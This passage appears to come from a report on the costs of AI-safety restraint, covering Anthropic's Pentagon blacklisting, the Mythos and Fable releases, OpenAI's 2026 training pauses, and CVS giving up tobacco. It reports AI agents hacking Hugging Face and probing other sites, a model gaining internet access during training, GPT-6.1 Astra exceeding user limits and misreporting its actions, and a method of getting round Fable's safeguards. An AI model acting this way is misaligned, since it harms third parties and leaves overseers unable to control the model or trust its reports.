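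The formal letter arrived on 4 March. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the letter applied only where a customer used Claude directly in a Pentagon contract, so a defence contractor could keep using Claude for everything else. Amodei also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it had replaced Claude, because American forces were engaged in major combat operations. Anthropic was therefore objecting to much less than military work in general.

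### OpenAI signs the same evening

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. In terms of the sale alone, OpenAI had fully replaced Anthropic within a day.

OpenAI's agreement is harder to compare with the terms Anthropic had refused. OpenAI said it would not allow mass domestic surveillance or let its technology direct autonomous weapons, and claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It provides its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot install them on a drone, and it runs its own software to detect forbidden uses. But the contract language OpenAI published also lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", which is close to the wording Anthropic had rejected.

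Many users were unconvinced. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that by Monday Altman had admitted the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amended contract bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. According to Axios, Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

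The word "intentionally" gives the department some leeway. Still, Anthropic's refusal probably improved the terms of OpenAI's deal. The refusal had made domestic surveillance a public issue just before OpenAI signed, and OpenAI strengthened the wording on surveillance three days later.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's refusal influenced anyone else. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In July Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts. If even one of the eight agreed to a contract without limits, the military can use that company's model to do what Anthropic refused to help with.

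### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic a risk, so the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the ban on 27 March while the case continued. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

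The final rulings split the same way. In August the San Francisco court found that the government had broken the law and retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about how AI should be used, which the First Amendment protects. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it builds into Claude to block work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

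That reasoning could apply to other AI developers too. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every AI developer trains its models and can update them, and OpenAI's agreement explicitly lets it run and update its own filters. The department could probably apply the same label to any lab that enforces limits on its models, but it has so far chosen not to.

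Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that it raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government.

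### The business Anthropic lost

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarised court filings from March in which Anthropic's executives described the damage.

| Business lost or at risk | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | more than $150 million a year |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026, if defence contractors cut ties | more than $500 million a year |
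| A partner's switch to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | more than $100 million in expected sales |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | about $180 million |
| One contract paused, another halved | $15 million and $5 million |
| Total effect on 2026 revenue, as forecast by the finance chief | "multiple billions of dollars" |

The executives were trying to persuade judges to act quickly, so they had a strong incentive to describe the worst case. Disrupted negotiations can resume, and some of the customers may have signed later. But the specific examples are fairly credible, because they concern particular customers and making a false statement to a court is risky.

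The Pentagon contracts alone were worth about 1% of Anthropic's roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue in February. The designation that punished Anthropic for refusing the two uses put much more revenue at risk, mostly from other customers, many of whom it did not legally affect. One financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, and more than 100 business customers wrote to ask what associating with Anthropic might mean for them.

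The punishment also affected companies that had built products on Claude. The design software company Figma told investors in May that it might struggle to sell to the government if Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). A software company choosing a model to build on now has to consider whether the government might ban it, which counts against a developer known for refusing requests.

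As of October, the prospectus still described the damage as a possibility. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company also warned of lasting harm to its reputation even if it won in court (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

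### Downloads and uninstalls

Consumers took Anthropic's side, at least for a few days. The most widely repeated figure is a 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. It comes from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by Lee (2026) of the market research firm Sensor Tower. Over the four days to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times their level in the previous month.

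Sensor Tower did not say how many people that was, but the figures for active users suggest the number was small despite the large percentage increase. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people use it less at weekends, and compared with a week earlier they were down only 2%. Worldwide, ChatGPT gained 3% on the Monday.

Claude did better. Its US downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. On 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some new users paid. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

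The dispute also cannot explain all of Claude's rise in the charts. The app ranked 124th on 28 January and had already reached the twenties by 22 February, five days before the government blacklisted the company. Lee also mentions a new feature that made switching easier by letting people import another chatbot's memory of them.

### Revenue before and after

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to company figures reported by Particle.news. Later stock market filings broadly support this growth. Financial Express reported second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion. Subtracting that from the first-half total leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so quarterly revenue more than doubled just after the government banned the company.

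Very little of that growth can have come from people who downloaded Claude in protest. Businesses supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). If everyone else accounted for a fifth of the $14 billion, doubling their spending would have added less than $3 billion to annualised revenue, which rose by $33 billion. Business customers were mostly buying more of what they already used. PitchBook counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, and estimated conservatively that existing customers were increasing their spending by 40% annually.

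Growth this fast also makes it hard to see how much revenue the ban cost Anthropic. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and we cannot tell from its accounts whether the figure would have been $35 billion without the ban. The US government tried to drive customers away from Anthropic, yet in the following quarter the company still could not find enough computing power for the customers it had.

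The finance chief's fears about funding look exaggerated. He had told the court that the ban could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. In late May, less than three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion.

### Google and Project Maven

Google gave up military work in 2018 under pressure from its staff. It was supplying image-recognition software to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, the company announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

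After Google left Maven, other contractors took over, above all the data-analysis company Palantir, and the programme grew into one of the US military's most important AI systems. Google was one of the best companies in the world at image recognition, so its departure may have slowed the programme for a time, but it did not prevent the military from getting what it wanted.

In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. The ban had lasted less than seven years, during which competitors built up the military business Google had turned down. Fifteen months after dropping it, Google was among the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon.

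Google's withdrawal hurt it less than Anthropic's refusal hurt Anthropic because the government let Google leave quietly. Google lost one contract and kept selling other services to federal agencies. Its own employees were demanding restraint, so it might have lost more staff by continuing with Maven than by withdrawing. Limits on what a company sells may help it keep people who worry about how customers will use their work.

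### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. It had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*. Criminals with the same model could have found such flaws before anyone repaired them.

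Anthropic therefore offered Mythos only through a programme called Project Glasswing, for organisations that would use it to protect their own and other people's software. The programme began with 12 founding members, including Amazon's cloud business, and about 40 other operators of critical infrastructure. They paid $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, five times the price of Anthropic's best public model, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release.

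Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By then, finding flaws had become easier than checking them, reporting them and repairing the software, which Anthropic acknowledged took longer. The head start it gave defenders therefore helped only as far as they could make repairs in that time.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fortune (2026) described it as the first broad release of a model from this much more powerful class. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and selected organisations can apply for a Mythos version with fewer restrictions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released later in 2026, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored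 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so customers with ordinary work lose very little by using the public version.

### What Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost in those nine weeks. Its second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion works out to about $8 billion for nine weeks. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by a tenth, the delay cost about $800 million. The tenth is only a guess, and the real loss was probably smaller. Anthropic was already short of computing power, so running Mythos for new customers would have left fewer chips to run Claude for existing ones.

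Even if partners took all of the free usage, it would have come to less than 1% of that quarter's revenue. In return, Anthropic got enormous publicity and close relationships with dozens of large organisations. Withholding the model may have paid for itself, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a serious loss for safety.

Competitors took some months to build anything similar. By late 2026 OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which scored 61% on a test of cyberattack skills, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. But each lab used its own set of tasks, so the scores don't show which model is better.

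When Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, it copied Anthropic's restriction rather than exploiting it, the opposite of what happened with chatbots in 2022. This may be partly because a powerful hacking tool frightens its own maker more than a chatbot does. By October, Google had also seen what the US government could do to a company that released such a model too freely.

### Three days of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an export control order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its other models stayed available.

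The order did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the method find a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It had also spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the launch. The company argued that no frontier lab could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

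Anthropic was obeying an order it considered mistaken, so this was not restraint on its part, but it is a rare case of customers suddenly losing a leading model. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, as saying that teams which had planned for any model to disappear overnight "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from the investment newsletter Weiss Ratings, reports that Legion LegalTech, which makes legal drafting software, went to federal court. Legion argued that the government had no authority to cut off its Canadian developers, who had been using Fable.

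These reactions come from only two companies, and nobody had had more than three days to become dependent on the public model. Most customers could return to the Claude model they had used the week before. The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored both models. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) expected foreign customers to gradually switch to models from their own countries, but he offered no data.

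Anthropic's revenue grew much more slowly in the following quarter than in the spring, but Mowshowitz mainly blames other things: customers disliked several of the new Claude models, OpenAI's were impressive, and some people claim that usage dips in summer. He also mentions a voluntary safety measure. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to catch people trying to get around Fable's safeguards, which companies with strict confidentiality rules find hard to accept. Anthropic admitted in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". It has since announced a system that would monitor the data on the customer's own storage, so those companies could use the model without Anthropic keeping a copy.

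A longer shutdown might disrupt many companies. In a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier switched off its service the next day. A pause in training would not switch off any service, but companies that lined up a second supplier after June would find it easier to leave a paused lab if its models fell behind.

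## OpenAI pauses training and cancels a model, 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its most advanced models and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The pauses began five weeks after the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its newest models seemed capable of serious cyberattacks and did not reliably stay within their instructions.

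This is probably the closest any leading lab has come to the six-month pause in the example, but OpenAI never stopped all of its training. One pause lasted about two weeks and the other at most 11 days.

### What stopped in July and August

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that its models relied on during training, then restored it with many more restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That summer the company also went two weeks without reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for doing them well.

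OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the pause had ended. Customers and investors therefore had little chance to react while it lasted. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the pause began.

OpenAI began a separate slowdown on 7 August because it had tested Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, and could not rule out that the model had reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. The company's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This rule delayed some training, unlike Anthropic's promise to pause, which Anthropic withdrew before it had delayed any. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety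 standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company gave no start date. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

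### What the summer pause cost

OpenAI said that raising its security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure equals only a few hours of OpenAI's revenue, which averaged nearly $110 million a day that quarter. The engineers' time and the delayed research probably cost much more.

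OpenAI now uses other AI systems to check what its models do during training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, such as the computing models use to attempt tasks in a training run. The increase in OpenAI's total computing is smaller, because much of that total goes to other uses, such as serving ordinary customers. A rival that skips the monitoring can do more training with the same chips, and it keeps that advantage after a pause ends.

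OpenAI reported that in the week after the 7 August restrictions, the number of chips it assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Its use of chips for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips in question, roughly 25 had been used for Astra and 75 for other models. After the restrictions, about 10 were used for Astra and 88 for other models, because researchers had found other experiments to run. Only two were no longer used for this kind of training.

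A lab that restricts one dangerous model can therefore keep most of its chips and staff busy. This limits the disruption to the lab but also makes the restriction less effective at slowing it down, although experiments on weaker models probably advance the frontier less than experiments on the strongest one. The figures cover only one week and one type of training. The broader shutdown on 20 July had a larger effect. Reinforcement learning computing fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to meet the new rules, and most of the computing Astra used until 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

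### Between the pauses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after slowing the model's development. It was the first model that OpenAI rated as critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI offered it first to selected organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days, but restricted its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

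The launch shows how limited the summer pause was. Customers who had not followed the news would have noticed only that the new model came somewhat later than it might have.

### The September pause and the cancelled model

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rules it had announced in August required staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert.

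OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models, and stopped using them internally for work with software tools. It resumed on 1 October and counts the pause as 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on the day of the incident. An Associated Press report, republished as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dates the decision to Friday 25 September, which would make the full pause six days. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

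During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately reported several weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

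On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in the 20 September incident (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other qualities (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). A model that persists longer at a hard task is also more likely to go beyond what its user authorised.

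OpenAI probably had commercial reasons for the decision too. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, and businesses that gave it access to their files and accounts would soon have complained. OpenAI was also reviewing its models' past behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It could have lost more customers by releasing a less obedient model during that review than by waiting.

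OpenAI still had a new model to sell despite the cancellation. At its developer conference that autumn, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. It also kept refining the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not lose everything it had spent on the training. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI had planned the cancelled launch for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better top model.

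### What rivals did meanwhile

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Shuts down a service used in training |
| From late July | Anthropic | Pauses some training for several weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows development of Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces its two-week pause |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Discloses its own pause |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Astra |
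| 20 September | OpenAI | Incident that leads to another pause |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases new Claude models |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| 28 October | Google | Launches Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases more Claude models |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Anthropic disclosed on 1 September that it too had paused some training. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The pause came after its models took unauthorised actions in two incidents that came to light in late July, one of them during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The company told reporters that it had paused to set up live monitoring and make its test environments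 more secure, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. It probably overlapped with OpenAI's, so OpenAI's strongest competitor was also moving more slowly that summer. Although each company acted alone, the effect was closer to a brief joint slowdown.

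OpenAI's restraint probably did not cause Anthropic's, since Anthropic had its own incidents to deal with, but it may have made Anthropic more willing to talk about its pause. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026).

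Meta had also disclosed unauthorised hacking by its models, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down. Google released its Gemini 4 models soon after OpenAI resumed training. Google must have begun work on them long before it could have known about either pause, so their timing is almost no evidence of how Google responds when a competitor stops. A response to the pauses would show up in later models, or in any money and staff that Google moved to training during the summer, which outsiders cannot see.

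### Did OpenAI fall behind?

OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic earlier in the year. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was no longer releasing models as fast as its rivals. Over the following weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on Artificial Analysis's general performance index.

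GPT-6.2 Astra then recovered some of the lost ground. The index scores below come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

| Model | Index score, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 |

OpenAI's own comparisons are more flattering. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. Fable's score excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model took over. OpenAI also chose which tests to publish, and companies naturally choose those on which their products do well.

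In November, OpenAI was still slightly behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index, by three points, though it was ahead on price and on certain tests. The pauses may have contributed to the gap, but OpenAI was already behind before July, and Anthropic had paused too. A few weeks of restraint probably explain very little of the gap, though we cannot say how much without knowing when OpenAI would have released its models had it not stopped.

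### Customers and revenue

OpenAI's sales grew quickly during the quarter that contained most of both pauses. Its annualized revenue was a little over $25 billion at the end of February, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI tops US$25 billion in annualised revenue, The Information reports*. By the end of September it was about $50 billion, the company told investors, as reported in World Journal's *OpenAI單季營收首破100億美元 虧損率有收斂跡象*. The number of paying ChatGPT users had risen to about 100 million, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss, which excludes employees' share awards, grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109% because revenue grew much faster.

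The pauses may still have hurt OpenAI. People who signed up in September were paying for models that OpenAI had already finished, and GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale that month. The Straits Times reported that price cuts and better agents also helped sign-ups. If the pauses delayed a model that would otherwise have been released in December, customers could not have noticed its absence by the end of the third quarter.

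The fourth quarter has gone worse. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized run rate was about $12 billion below its outlook for the quarter, or about $1 billion a month. Insiders mostly blamed GPT-6.2, but sales had already stopped growing in October, the month OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelling that model may well have slowed its growth somewhat.

A billion dollars a month probably far overstates that cost, because it counts the whole shortfall as a result of the cancellation. Rivals released strong models that autumn, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold badly if users had found it untrustworthy. But the estimate could be too low if OpenAI had already lowered its outlook after cancelling the model.

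In October, reports corrected OpenAI's revenue run rate from $70 billion to $50 billion, but no customers had left. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), the higher figure came from investors, who had guessed $40 billion for August and then added the 70% growth that OpenAI reported to them.

### Fundraising and the stock market listing

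In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. By mid-November, after two pauses and a cancelled model, it had raised about $15 billion of a new round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, nearly 50% higher.

They were less generous than OpenAI had first hoped, but Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes this to growing doubt about whether the industry could sustain its enormous infrastructure spending. Investors with that worry might even welcome a company that trained a little less.

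Safety concerns may have settled OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing, but the idea of a delay did not start with them. In June, when share prices were volatile, OpenAI was already considering a delay until 2027, according to a New York Times report cited in Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date if business went well enough, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). On 12 September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that, given everything happening with safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Anthropic, which had also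 paused some training that summer, still listed in November.

Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in March, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or achieving artificial general intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. Listing in 2027 instead of 2026 could postpone a sum more than twice what OpenAI had raised in the new round by mid-November. Altman said the company felt no pressure to list, and its cash reserves were large enough for it to wait.

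### Staff

Several senior people left OpenAI around the time of the summer pause. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, chief futurist, who had once led a team on the company's mission; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios gave no reasons for their departures, but all four had worked mainly on safety, ethics or the company's mission, so they seem unlikely to have left because they could no longer train large models.

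Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause. He offered no figures, and his organisation favours stronger safety measures. His argument is still plausible, because the pause gave employees who worried about safety a reason to stay after the break-in at Hugging Face had added to their reasons for leaving.

The pauses were too short to test the opposite danger, that ambitious researchers would leave out of boredom. An 11-day pause is unlikely to make researchers change employer, and many of them moved to other experiments or helped rebuild the training systems. OpenAI's staff also had much less to object to than in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman with little explanation. This time Altman announced the pause himself, and he and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defended it in public.

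### What six months might cost

OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to a longer pause. Some of its stoppages were closer to emergency repairs than to a sacrifice, because its agents had just broken into other people's systems and it had to secure its own before it could safely continue. Customers and investors may forgive that more readily than a pause over a danger nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also launched a major model between its two pauses, and its closest rival had been pausing too, whereas in the six-month example the company launches nothing and its rivals continue at full speed.

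How quickly models become outdated is more informative. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model on 3 September. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched it on Artificial Analysis's index at $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra. If OpenAI had released nothing after Astra, it would have been eight points behind Fable 5.2 by mid-November, with more than three months of the pause left. If a rival could match Sol's price, OpenAI would also have been charging about six times as much as that rival for the same quality.

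*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) offers some evidence on how fast customers would react. It studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from many companies. The paper finds that developers take up a new model quickly and its use settles within weeks. Some new models mostly take customers from existing ones, and others mostly bring in new demand. Many applications also use several models at once, so their developers can shift work from one company to another without ending a contract.

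OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so its users are likely to leave faster than most customers. ChatGPT subscribers have chat histories and habits there and may never look at a ranking. A large company may need months to test and approve a replacement. In March, businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI expected them to supply half by the end of the year. In a long pause, developers who pay by usage would probably leave within weeks, large companies over several months, and ordinary subscribers more slowly still.

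OpenAI earned $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows roughly how much revenue it would lose to a pause over the next two quarters, depending on how fast it would otherwise have grown and what happened to sales during the pause. The growth rates are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Growth per quarter without a pause | Revenue lost if sales stay flat | Revenue lost if sales fall 20% per quarter |
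|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.4 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 50% | $17.5 billion | $23.1 billion |

The top row is probably more accurate, because OpenAI's sales stopped growing in October even without a long pause. OpenAI has enough cash that even the largest loss in the table would not by itself bankrupt it, and it would save some of what it spends on training. But it already loses more than $10 billion a quarter, and it made its long-term spending commitments expecting much higher sales.

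A paused lab could slow its loss of customers by cutting prices. OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra, even though the new model is better. Customers who don't need the best model might stay for a large enough discount, although the lab would earn less from each.

Customers who switch labs easily can come back after a pause. OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic by some measures earlier in 2026, yet its revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when it launched GPT-6 and cut its prices. If developers still adopt new models within weeks, a lab that returned from a six-month pause with the best model could win many of them back by the summer. To build that model, the lab would have to catch up with rivals that had kept training for those six months, and it would have to rely on whichever researchers had stayed.

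## CVS stops selling cigarettes, 2014

OpenAI's pauses were too short to show how much of a lab's business its rivals would take over. There is better evidence from retail. In September 2014 CVS, a US pharmacy chain with more than 7,600 stores, stopped selling tobacco. Several groups of researchers later checked whether its customers had bought their cigarettes elsewhere.

### Why a pharmacy chain gave up tobacco

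On 5 February 2014, CVS promised to stop selling tobacco by 1 October. It finished on 3 September and changed its name from CVS Caremark to CVS Health. It kept selling chocolate, crisps and wine. According to Drug Store News' *CVS Caremark to stop selling tobacco in all store locations*, chief executive Larry Merlo argued that these products do little harm in moderation, whereas no amount of tobacco is safe.

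CVS expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, or 1.6% of its total, according to PBS. Tobacco accounted for $1.5 billion of this, and other goods that smokers bought on the same visits made up the rest. CVS Health's *2014 Annual Report to Stockholders* put the cost at about 17 cents a share per year, or just under 4% of that year's adjusted earnings.

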